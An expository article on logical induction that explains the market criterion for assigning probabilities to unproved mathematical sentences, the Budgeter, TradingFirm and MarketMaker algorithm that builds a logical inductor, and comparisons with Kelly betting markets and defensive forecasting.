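# Logical induction as a market: traders, betting budgets and wealth

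## What it means to beat a market in logical sentences

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method. A share in each statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on a given day is the probability assigned to the statement that day. The prices count as reasonable if no fairly fast betting program can win unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. Most of the theory consists of consequences of this condition.

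### A digit that nobody has computed

The 87,653rd digit of pi either is a 7 or isn't, and nothing that happens in the world will change that. A person who hasn't computed the digit still has to guess, and 10% seems a sensible probability that it is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how a coin landed. She can work out the digit by thinking harder, but not how the coin landed.

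The same problem arises whenever an agent must decide before finding a proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a program that can read another program's source code and must estimate how likely the other is to cooperate before it has found a proof either way.

But 10% breaks the laws of probability. Under those laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every sentence implies it, including "1+1=2", and she must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to "the digit is not a 7", so her probability for a 7 must be zero. The laws therefore allow only 0 or 1, and choosing correctly requires the computation she hasn't done. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

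One repair, found in work by Ian Hacking (1967) and Paul Christiano (2014), is to enforce the law only once someone has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction but doesn't determine which number to pick in the meantime, so 99% would be as acceptable as 10%.

Philosophers defend the laws of probability with the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made in the 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by a person's own probabilities, that together lose her money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives heads 40% and tails 40% will sell a $1 ticket on each for 40 cents. She takes in 80 cents and has to pay out $1. A person whose probabilities obey the laws is safe from this kind of loss. But Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookie who knows a digit of pi can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't, by buying a ticket on that digit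 for 10 cents when it is certain to pay $1. To be safe from every such bookie, a person would have to know every logical fact. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker standard that a limited reasoner could meet, and the market of logical induction is an attempt to supply one.

### Shares, proofs and plausible worlds

In logical induction, a market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between $0 and $1. The language might be that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. One can picture a dealer who posts the list each day and must buy or sell any number of shares at those prices.

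The market runs alongside a deductive process, a computable procedure that releases a growing finite set of proved sentences day by day, much as mathematicians might submit machine-checked proofs to a database. In the standard example, the process has released by day n every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters, so "1+1=2" comes out early and a true statement about a late digit of pi comes out much later. A good market should put high prices on provable sentences before the process releases them.

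While a sentence remains open, Garrabrant and colleagues value its shares in every world that the proofs so far allow. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has released by then. This requirement is deliberately weak. Until the process releases something that rules out "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is a 3" both being true, some plausible world makes both true. Such a world is impossible, but nobody has yet done the work needed to see that. A program can check in finite time whether a finite piece of a world fits the proofs so far, but no program can check, in general, whether it fits everything that arithmetic will ever prove.

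A trader is a sequence of daily strategies, and a strategy is a rule that turns the price history, including today's prices, into orders to buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if some program can output its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each order records the cash spent or received as well as the shares. If a strategy buys 3 shares of one sentence at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of another at 30 cents, it spends a net 60 cents. A trader may also sell shares it does not hold, in which case it owes $1 for each if the sentence is true.

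It follows that every trade is worth exactly zero at the market's own prices on the day. What a trader gains or loses depends on how those prices compare with the truth, or with later prices. Write sᵢ(φ) for the number of shares of the sentence φ that the trader buys on day i (negative for sales), Pᵢ(φ) for the price that day, and W(φ) for 1 if the world W makes φ true and 0 if it makes φ false. The trader's net worth after day n, as judged by W, is then

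W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) = the sum, over all days i up to n and all sentences φ, of sᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)),

where Tᵢ stands for the whole trade of day i. The plausible net worths of the trader are the members of the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is a plausible world on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound.

### What counts as exploitation

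Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share daily, and the deductive process releases the sentence only on day 100. Through day 99, the sentence is still false in some plausible world, and in that world the trader has lost 50 cents on every share, for a total of $49.50 by day 99. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is up 50 cents on every share, which comes to $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000. In general, if the sentence is released on day t, the trader's possible loss never exceeds 50 cents times t, while its winnings grow without limit.

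A trader's gains can count even if the sentences it bought are never proved. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two sentences A and B such that arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Before "A or B" is proved, a plausible world can make both sentences false, which leaves the trader down $5. Afterwards, every plausible world makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10, which is $5 more than they cost. The trader would never receive this money if the dealer paid out only on proved sentences, but the gain still counts, and a trader who could go on buying at those prices would exploit the market. So a market that no trader can exploit cannot keep the two prices adding up to 50 cents once "A or B" has been proved.

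Without the lower bound in the definition, every market could be beaten. Take a sentence that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, so that on every day some plausible world makes it true and another makes it false. Let one trader buy a share of it every day and another sell one every day. The buyer gains $1 minus the price each day in a world where the sentence is true, and the seller gains the price in a world where it is false. These two gains add up to $1 a day, so at least one of them grows without limit, whatever the prices are. If unlimited plausible gains were enough, at least one of these two traders would therefore beat any given market. With the lower bound, neither beats a market that holds the price at 50 cents, because each also loses 50 cents a day in the worlds where its bet is wrong.

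The bound does not protect a market in which the price of such a sentence sinks towards zero. A trader can then buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. This counts as exploitation because the trader never spends more than $1 in total, its number of shares grows without limit, and there is always a plausible world in which all of them pay. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this sort to prove that a market nobody can exploit never drives the price of an unrefuted sentence to zero.

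The same kind of floor appears in the theory of random sequences. In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) admits only traders whose losses never exceed a fixed credit, and lets them bet on a price that rises or falls with each successive bit of a sequence. By a standard result, a sequence is "computably random" exactly when no computable trader of this kind makes unbounded gains on it. Svozil's traders must stay within their credit on every price history that could have occurred, whereas a trader in logical induction must do so only on the prices the market posted, but in every world that was plausible at the time.

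### A sentence about its own price

Some sentences are about the market itself, because the prices are computable and arithmetic can describe computations. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the dealer posts 40 cents, the sentence is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 60 cents. If the dealer posts 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells a share keeps the whole price.

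Suppose a trader buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one share at any other price. This trader gains at least 50 cents no matter what the dealer does. There is a new version of the sentence every day, so the trader can keep repeating the bet, and by waiting for each bet to settle before placing the next, the trader never has more than 50 cents at stake. This strategy would beat any market.

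The jump from buying to selling causes the problem, so Garrabrant and colleagues require the size of each order to be a continuous function of the prices. A strategy may combine past and present prices with rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by a quantity that is never less than 1. A trader who buys a share at 49 cents and sells one at 51 cents must therefore trade nothing at some price in between. The switch can still happen within as narrow a price range as one likes, such as a thousandth of a cent. The restriction can be read as meaning that a trader sees prices only to finite precision. In the long run, a logical inductor's prices for these daily sentences do approach 50 cents.

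This restriction is mild in most cases. One of the sample strategies compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", which is true in the same plausible worlds. If the prices differ by 5 cents, it buys 0.05 shares of the cheaper sentence and sells 0.05 shares of the more expensive one. The order shrinks smoothly to zero as the gap closes, and the profit is certain as long as the gap remains.

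### Why prices settle

One consequence is the convergence theorem: if no efficiently computable trader exploits a market, then the price of every sentence approaches a limit. The theorem is proved by assuming that some price never settles and constructing a trader that profits from it. The obvious trader fails because of the floor on losses.

Suppose the price of a sentence keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents, and a trader buys when it is low and sells when it is high, for a profit of 20 cents a share. The price may stay low for many days at a stretch, and if the trader buys on each of them, its batches can grow: first 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000. The first batch costs $4 and sells for $6. The second costs $40, so while holding it the trader is down $38 in any plausible world where the sentence is false. Selling it puts the trader $22 ahead. The third batch costs $400, and the worst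 case is a loss of $378. With a fourth batch of 10,000 shares, the worst case would be a loss of $3,778. Every batch makes money, but the trader's plausible net worths have no lower bound as the batches keep growing, so it does not exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues fix the plan by capping the holding at one share. Let p be the midpoint of the swing, and suppose the price falls below p − ε and rises above p + ε infinitely often. In the example, p is 50 cents and ε is just under 10 cents. A trader holding H shares, with H between 0 and 1, buys at most 1 − H shares when the price is low and sells at most H when it is high. To keep the strategy continuous, buy orders grow from zero at p − ε/2 to full size at p − ε, and sell orders grow from zero at p + ε/2 to full size at p + ε.

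The accounting is short. Each share, or fraction of one, changes hands at a price at least ε/2 better than p. So the trader's cash is never less than

−p + (ε/2) × (total number of shares bought and sold so far).

The −p term accounts for the one share the trader may be holding. Whatever it holds is worth at least zero in any world, so its net worth never falls below −p, which is a loss of 50 cents in the example. Because the price keeps crossing the whole range, the holding keeps going from 0 to 1 and back, so the total number of shares traded and the trader's cash both grow without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the assumption.

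The only thing the trader needs to know in advance about the price's swings is the two constants p and ε, which are fixed in its program from the start. There is a trader for every choice of rational constants, and the criterion covers all of them, so one of them has the right values even if nobody can say which. For the same reason, the theorem gives no date by which a price will have settled.

Similar traders show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, which is why the prices can be called probabilities. If the price of a proved sentence stayed at 95 cents, for instance, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 5 cents each time with no risk. The limiting price is therefore $1 for every provable sentence and $0 for every refutable one, and when two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of theirs.

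### The criterion beside the Dutch book

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists for every deductive process. Here "efficiently computable" means computable in polynomial time, a limit chosen only for convenience. If traders had to finish within, say, n² steps, the resulting markets could run faster but would miss more patterns.

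*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes the set-up as a Dutch book argument with computable bookies. De Finetti's bookie may know anything and needs only one guaranteed win to show that someone's probabilities are incoherent, whereas a trader in the market has limited time to compute and has to keep winning without limit. So a logical inductor may sell a share in a claim about the 87,653rd digit of pi for 10 cents and lose 90 cents if the claim is true. It may even post prices on a given day that contradict each other. But it cannot forever keep making a kind of mistake that some efficient program could turn into unlimited profit at limited risk.

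A major limitation of the criterion is that it doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. If the prices of the first million days were replaced with nonsense, a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor. Whether the criterion is still worth having depends on how much follows from it, and the evidence that a lot does is good. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to meet only two, being computable and being hard to exploit in practice, and then derived ten others, including calibration (roughly, about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% turn out to be true) and trust in one's own future beliefs. They compare this with the Dutch book argument for probability theory, in which a single ban on sure losses also yields a whole set of laws. They acknowledge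 that the derived properties hold only in the limit, or with errors that may shrink very slowly.

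## The algorithm: budgets, weights and prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one trader, called the trading firm, and then chooses each day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing.

Every day the algorithm runs three subroutines. Budgeter caps what each trader can lose, TradingFirm adds up the capped orders, and MarketMaker sets the prices. The caps are needed because one trader's losses can hide another's gains when their orders are combined. If one trader gains $1 a day from the market and another loses $1 a day, together they break even, so a market could keep the pair from winning while the first trader went on exploiting it.

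### Budgeter

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b whole dollars, and produces a copy of the trader that never falls more than b dollars behind in any plausible world. As before, Tₙ is the original trader's order on day n, and W(Tₙ) is its gain in the world W. While the budget lasts, the copy's order on day n is

As long as a trader has not already exhausted its budget b, the algorithm scales its day-n trade Tₙ to Tₙ × the smallest value, over all worlds W plausible on day n, of 1 / max(1, −W(Tₙ) / (b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁))).

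Here b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁) is the money the trader has left in world W if it started with b dollars, and −W(Tₙ) is what today's order would lose there. If the trader can afford the loss in every plausible world, the multiplier is 1 and the copy places the order in full. Otherwise Budgeter shrinks the whole order until the copy can afford it in all of them. If the original trader was down by b dollars or more in some plausible world on any earlier day, the copy stops trading permanently.

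For example, suppose a trader is down $1.50 in one plausible world, today's order would lose another $1 there, and no other world limits the order. The copy with a budget of $2 has 50 cents left in that world, so it places the order at half size and ends the day $2 down. The original trader places the full order and ends the day $2.50 down, which is over the $2 budget, so this copy stops trading for good. The copy with a budget of $4 has $2.50 left, so it places the full order.

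Budgeter shrinks an order only when the original trader is about to overrun the budget, so a shrunken order is always the copy's last. Before that, the copy places the same orders as the original.

The shut-off is permanent even if the trader turns out to have been right. The earlier trader pays 50 cents a day for a share of "1+1=2", which the deductive process releases on day 100. After 20 days, the copy with a budget of $10 has lost all of it in the worlds where the sentence is false, so it stops trading. On day 100 its 20 shares are worth $10 more than they cost, but the copy still can't trade. The copy with a budget of $50 keeps trading, because the most it can lose before day 100 is $49.50.

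Budgeter calculates a trader's losses in each plausible world, without using current market prices. Suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence at 60 cents and the price then falls to 10 cents. An ordinary broker would record a loss of 50 cents. Budgeter still counts a loss of 60 cents in the worlds where the sentence is false and a gain of 40 cents in the worlds where it is true. Only the trader's own orders and new proofs can change the trader's worst case. If the deductive process releases the sentence, the worlds where it is false are no longer plausible, and the worst case goes from a loss of 60 cents to a gain of 40 cents.

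A program can compute all this because it depends only on the truth values of the sentences the trader has traded, and these have finitely many combinations. The multiplier varies continuously with today's prices, so the copy's orders satisfy the same continuity rule as any other trader's.

### TradingFirm

The firm needs a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. No algorithm can determine in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and use the polynomial to limit the program's running time. On day n, the k-th trader runs the program in the k-th pair for at most the number of steps given by the polynomial's value at n. If the program outputs a valid strategy within that limit, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades that day. Every trader on the list is therefore efficiently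 computable, and every efficiently computable trader is on the list, because some pair combines its program with a large enough polynomial.

Trader k joins the firm on day k, so the firm has only finitely many traders on any day. A trader whose gains would be unlimited if it started on day 1 still has unlimited gains when it starts late, because the orders it misses could have changed its net worth by at most a fixed amount.

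For each trader, the firm runs a copy at every budget: $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of the k-th trader's copy with budget b by the weight 2^(−k−b), and its own order for the day is

the sum, over all k and b, of 2^(−k−b) × (the order of trader k's copy with budget b).

The firm needs a copy of each trader at every budget because nobody knows in advance how much a winning trader will have to risk. A winning trader's losses are limited, but the limit could be any size. For example, the buyer of "1+1=2" would need $500 instead of $50 if the deductive process took 1,000 days to release the sentence. A single budget would shut off any winner that needed more. With a copy at every budget, at least one copy of each winner has enough money to trade exactly as the original does.

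The weights keep the firm's total stakes finite. The copies of the first trader can lose at most (1/4 × $1) + (1/8 × $2) + (1/16 × $3) + …, which comes to $1. The second trader's copies can lose at most 50 cents, the third's 25 cents, and so on, so all the copies together can lose at most $2. A weight depends only on the trader's place on the list and the size of the copy's budget, so it doesn't change with how well the copy does. Some weights are extremely small, such as that of a copy with a budget of $50, which is less than one quadrillionth. The proof still works, because unlimited gains remain unlimited after multiplication by any positive number.

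Each trader has infinitely many copies, so the firm's order is an infinite sum. A program can still compute it, because all the copies with large enough budgets place the same order. The formulas in a trader's strategies limit the size of its orders, so a program can find a whole number C greater than the most the trader could have lost by the end of the day at any prices. If C is 5, the copies with budgets of $6, $7, $8 and so on all place the original order in full, and their weights add up to 2^(−k−5). The firm therefore computes the orders of the other five copies separately and treats the rest as a single copy with that combined weight.

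### MarketMaker

TradingFirm passes its order to MarketMaker as a formula that gives the number of shares to trade at each possible set of prices. MarketMaker then finds prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that such prices exist by means of a price-adjustment map. The map raises the price of a sentence if the firm would buy it at the current prices and lowers the price if the firm would sell it:

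new price = max(0, min(1, current price + number of shares the firm orders at current prices)).

"Logical Induction" concedes that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the argument depends only on the map's fixed point, a set of prices that the map leaves unchanged. If the firm buys a sentence at these prices, the sentence must already cost $1, because otherwise the map would raise its price. Likewise, any sentence the firm sells must already be priced at zero. Nobody can profit from buying at $1 or selling at zero, so the firm gains nothing in any world.

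A fixed point exists by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex region to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The region here is a cube with one dimension for each sentence the firm trades, and each point of the cube is a set of prices between $0 and $1. The proof needs the continuity rule because it makes the traders' orders, and therefore the map, continuous.

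Suppose only two copies trade in a certain sentence, with weights 1/4 and 1/8. When the price is p, the first orders 0.9 − p shares and the second orders 0.3 − p, where a negative number means a sale. After weighting, the firm's order is

(1/4)(0.9 − p) + (1/8)(0.3 − p),

which is zero at p = 0.70. At 70 cents the first copy's weighted order is to buy 0.05 shares and the second's is to sell 0.05 shares. The firm as a whole trades nothing. If the sentence is true, the first copy contributes a gain of 1.5 cents and the second an equal loss, so in effect the two copies are betting against each other.

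Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to find the fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly may not reach it. If the firm ordered 5(0.5 − p) shares, the fixed point would be 50 cents, but starting from $1, the price would alternate between $0 and $1 forever. Fixed points can also be irrational numbers, which the algorithm can't output as prices.

MarketMaker therefore approximates the fixed point. It searches through all finite lists of rational prices and stops at the first one where the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Each test is finite because it depends only on the truth values of the sentences the firm trades. The firm gains nothing at the fixed point, and its gain changes continuously with the prices. Any rational prices close enough to the fixed point will therefore pass, so the search must end.

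*Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher 2017) summarises the test as requiring every share the firm buys to cost more than 1 − 2^(−n) dollars and every share it sells to cost less than 2^(−n). The actual test limits only the firm's total gain, so it is looser and allows a small purchase at a middling price. It is very loose at first. With the two copies above, any price from 2 cents to $1 would pass on day 2, when the limit is 25 cents. If the copies placed the same orders on day 10, the price would have to be between about 69.2 and 70.3 cents. Early prices can therefore depend largely on the order in which MarketMaker tries the lists.

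MarketMaker also doesn't use the deductive process. It tests prices against every combination of true and false, including those that the proofs have already ruled out. Proofs affect prices through Budgeter. Suppose the deductive process has released a sentence and its price is still 60 cents. A trader that sells a share every day loses 40 cents each time in every plausible world, so each of its copies eventually runs out of money. A trader that buys a share every day can't lose in any plausible world, so its copies keep trading. As the sellers' copies drop out, the remaining orders push the price towards $1.

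### Why no trader can exploit these prices

The algorithm repeats the three steps every day. TradingFirm computes its order from all past prices, and MarketMaker uses that order to set that day's prices.

The limits on the firm's gains and losses together prove that no efficiently computable trader exploits the resulting market. MarketMaker limits the firm's gain to at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3 and so on, so the firm's total gain is always less than $1. Suppose some efficiently computable trader did exploit the market. One of its copies would have a large enough budget to trade as the original does, and that copy's gains would have no upper limit, even after weighting. All the other copies together can lose at most $2, so the firm's gains would have no upper limit either. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no such trader exists.

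The lemmas behind this proof also imply a limit on what each copy can win. Let X be the profit, before weighting, of trader k's copy with budget b, as judged by any plausible world on any day. The firm's total gain is at least 2^(−k−b) × X − 2, because the other copies can't lose more than $2, and it is less than 1. Therefore

X < 3 × 2^(k+b).

The third trader's copy with a budget of $2, for instance, can never be as much as $96 ahead.

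This limit gives a rough idea of how long the market can keep making a mistake. If the third trader's $2 copy gained 5 cents a day in every plausible world, the mistake could last fewer than 1,920 days. For the hundredth trader's $2 copy, the limit is about 1.5 × 10³¹ dollars, so the same mistake could last about 3 × 10³² days. These are upper limits, and the market may correct a mistake much sooner. Still, the guarantee is much weaker for traders further down the list, and the order of the list is arbitrary.

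### The cost of finding prices

The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. If the firm trades ten sentences and MarketMaker considers only prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ possible price lists, and each may need testing against 1,024 combinations of true and false. The search can get harder over time, because the number of sentences can grow as new traders join and the limit on the firm's gain halves every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the runtime "abysmal" and don't give a figure for it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers.

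A cleverer search might not help much. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025), general-purpose methods for finding approximate fixed points are in many cases not qualitatively better than brute force. This applies to "black-box" problems, in which a method can only evaluate the map at individual points. MarketMaker has an explicit formula for the firm's order, so a faster method for this problem could still exist.

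The price of every provable sentence approaches $1, but even with faster computation, there would be no general way to calculate how many days it takes to get close. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above a chosen level below $1, such as 90 cents.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a function existed. Then a program could run two searches side by side to find out whether any given sentence is provable. One would look for a proof, and the other for a day on which the price is lower than the function allows for a provable sentence. For example, if the function gives day 500 for a level of 90 cents, and the price on day 501 is 85 cents, then the sentence is not provable.

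One of the two searches always succeeds. If the sentence is provable, the first search eventually finds a proof, and the second never finds a price that is too low. If the sentence is not provable, the logical inductor's price for it approaches a limit below $1, so the second search succeeds once it tries a level above that limit and a late enough day. The program would therefore decide whether each sentence of arithmetic has a proof, which no program can do.

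This argument assumes only that the prices are computable and meet the logical induction criterion, so it applies to every computable logical inductor, however efficient. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how much a logical inductor computes each day and how many days its prices take to settle, but they leave its form as an open question.

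## How traders' wealth compares with Kelly betting

In the logical induction algorithm, a trader that gains money can risk more, and one that loses its budget has to stop. Wealth also moves from losers to winners in a market of people who bet by the Kelly rule, and there it moves exactly according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Logical induction shares some of this mechanism, but its traders' wealth does not follow Bayes' rule.

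### A market of Kelly bettors

Kelly betting, proposed by John Kelly in 1956, means staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a bettor believes that a sentence has an 80% chance of being true, and a share costs 60 cents. Staking everything would maximise her expected money, but if she did this ten times in a row, she would have about an 89% chance of going broke. Maximising the expected logarithm rules out such bets, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

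Let w be her wealth, q her probability for the sentence and p the price. If she buys s shares, she ends up with w + s(1 − p) if the sentence is true and w − sp if it is false. She therefore chooses s to maximise

q ln(w + s(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(w − sp).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)),

where a negative number means a sale. At a price of 60 cents and a belief of 0.8, she spends half her wealth. Putting s back into the two outcomes shows that her wealth becomes wq/p if the sentence is true and w(1 − q)/(1 − p) if it is false.

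Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study a market in which everyone bets this way and ignores their own effect on the price. The price has to make purchases equal sales, so the orders of all bettors must add up to zero. If their wealth totals $1, this happens only at

p = the sum, over all bettors i, of wᵢqᵢ,

which is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth.

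One bettor has 60 cents and a belief of 0.8, and another has 40 cents and a belief of 0.3. The price is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The first bettor buys half a share from the second for 30 cents.

| Bettor | Belief | Wealth before | Wealth if true | Wealth if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 60 cents | 80 cents | 30 cents |
| Second | 0.3 | 40 cents | 20 cents | 70 cents |

Each bettor can be treated as a hypothesis, with her fraction of the total wealth, w, as the probability that the hypothesis is right. When the sentence turns out true, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by q, the probability that the hypothesis gave to the sentence, and divides by p, the overall probability of the sentence. The result, wq/p, is the bettor's new wealth. The price can therefore respond to evidence even when neither bettor changes her beliefs. If the two bettors next bet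 on a similar sentence with the same beliefs, the price will be 70 cents if the first sentence was true and 45 cents if it was false.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 bettors who started with equal wealth. Each held a fixed belief, chosen at random between 0 and 1, about the probability of an event that happened half the time. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the frequency of the event so far. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, the bettors with beliefs near two thirds were the richest.

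Many gamblers reduce their risk by staking only part of what the Kelly formula recommends. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full Kelly amount with the belief λq + (1 − λ)p, a weighted average of the bettor's own belief q and the market price p. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price kept fluctuating, as if the market gave recent events more weight than old ones.

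### How far behind the best bettor the market can fall

The same formula for wealth implies a limit on the market's errors. A common measure of error is log loss. If the outcome that occurred had a price of p, the loss for that round is ln(1/p), so confident mistakes produce large losses. Let L be the market's total loss after some number of rounds, and let Lᵢ be bettor i's total loss, calculated the same way from her own beliefs.

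Each round multiplies her wealth by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for it. Multiplying over all rounds gives a final wealth of wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ), where wᵢ is her initial wealth. The bettors only pass money among themselves, so nobody can ever have more than the whole dollar. Therefore wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ) ≤ 1, and taking logarithms gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

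This holds for every bettor, including the best one, and for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. With 1,000 equally wealthy bettors, the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This limit is roughly the loss from assigning 50% probability to each of ten outcomes, and it doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as extending this work to the case where the events are all the sentences of a formal language. The extension has no equally sharp bound on the errors.

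### Defensive forecasting

The algorithm's pricing method has a different precursor. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes a game between a Forecaster, a Skeptic who bets against the forecasts, and Reality. In each round, Skeptic first announces S(p), the number of shares he would buy at each possible forecast probability p. Forecaster then chooses p, and Reality decides whether the event happens. Skeptic gains S(p) × (1 − p) if it happens and loses S(p) × p if it doesn't.

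If Skeptic's order S is a continuous function of the forecast, Forecaster can prevent Skeptic from making money. If S is zero at some forecast, Forecaster chooses that forecast. Otherwise, S is either positive everywhere, in which case Forecaster chooses 100%, or negative everywhere, in which case Forecaster chooses 0%. Skeptic's order cannot make money at either of these forecasts. MarketMaker's ideal prices follow the same rule. With many sentences, the orders for one can depend on the price of another, which is why the 2016 proof needs Brouwer's theorem.

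A forecaster who is safe from Skeptic makes good forecasts only if Skeptic's strategy is a good test. Suppose Skeptic always buys a number of shares equal to a small fraction ε of his capital. If events happen more often than the forecasts imply, his capital grows exponentially. Vovk and colleagues show that if it never exceeds C times the starting amount, then over n rounds the frequency of the events exceeds the average forecast by at most

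ln C / (εn) + ε.

Defensive forecasting keeps C at 1, so the excess is at most ε. But Forecaster can pass this test by always forecasting 100%, which is useless. A better Skeptic combines many strategies, some betting for the event and others against it, and each betting only when the forecast is near a certain value. Forecasts that none of these strategies can beat match the observed frequencies at every level of confidence.

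In an experiment with a simplified version of logical induction, the forecasts for 1,000 random bits were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which essentially uses the frequency of ones so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. During the next 1,000 bits, which were all ones, they rose again but lingered near 50%.

The method also works for an event that happens exactly when the forecast probability of that event is below 50%. The forecasts approach 50%, as a logical inductor's prices do for sentences about their own price, and no continuous test can detect the remaining error.

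*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits the idea of continuous defensive forecasting essentially to Levin, with later rediscoveries by Kakade and Foster and by Takemura and colleagues. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe it as prediction by correcting past mistakes. Bets in the original game settle at the end of each round, but in logical induction a proof may take a million days or never come, so the algorithm has to use plausible worlds to value traders' unsettled bets.

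### What the traders share with Kelly bettors

A trader's starting stake acts somewhat like a prior probability. The weights 2^(−k−b) give traders earlier on the list more money to lose. A trader can also risk more after it gains. For example, a copy with a budget of $2 that has gained $3 in every plausible world can lose up to $5 on its next order. A trader that keeps losing eventually drops out.

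Budgeter sets only a maximum loss, so the algorithm never computes a Kelly stake. A trader can risk its whole budget on one sentence, lose it the next day, and never be able to trade again, whereas a Kelly bettor who gives both outcomes some probability always has money left.

A trader can still be written to bet like a Kelly bettor, which affects how quickly the market must correct a mistake. Under the limit on each copy's winnings, the hundredth trader's copy with a $2 budget could gain 5 cents a day for about 3 × 10³² days if it never raised its stakes. If the trader instead reinvested its gains, with each bet settling before the next, and its money grew by 5% a day in every plausible world, the copy would reach the same limit in fewer than 1,500 days. A mistake that allows reinvestment therefore can't last nearly as long. Where proofs are slow, the trader can't compound its gains in this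 way.

Slow proofs also mean that a trader doesn't have one definite amount of wealth. Suppose a copy with a budget of $2 buys a share for 60 cents. It then has $2.40 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true and $1.40 in those where it is false. Its next order must be affordable in both kinds of world, so it can't place an order that would lose $2.40 in all of them. It has gained money in every plausible world only once the sentence is proved or it sells the share for more than it paid. If the sentence can be neither proved nor refuted and its price never rises, the money stays tied up forever. In the simple market, Kelly bettors' bets are settled after every round, which is why Bayes' rule can apply to their wealth.

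Prices in logical induction needn't be an average of the traders' beliefs. Suppose the only trader orders p − 0.5 shares at price p, so it buys when the price is high and sells when it is low. Then $0, $0.50 and $1 are all fixed points of the price adjustment, and any belief we might attribute to the trader doesn't determine which one becomes the price. In a Kelly market, demand falls as the price rises, so only one price balances purchases and sales.

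### Experts who don't make predictions

Many methods in statistics and machine learning combine the predictions of several "experts" and give more weight to those that have predicted well. The Kelly market does this with wealth as the weight. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, uses all computable hypotheses about a sequence of observations as its experts. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after each observation. In market terms, each hypothesis is a Kelly bettor whose initial wealth depends on its simplicity. The theory is a standard ideal of prediction, but no program can fully implement it.

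Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. Just as Solomonoff's predictor receives only a string of zeros and ones, their algorithm has to price every sentence using only statements such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true", with no explanation of what the sentences mean.

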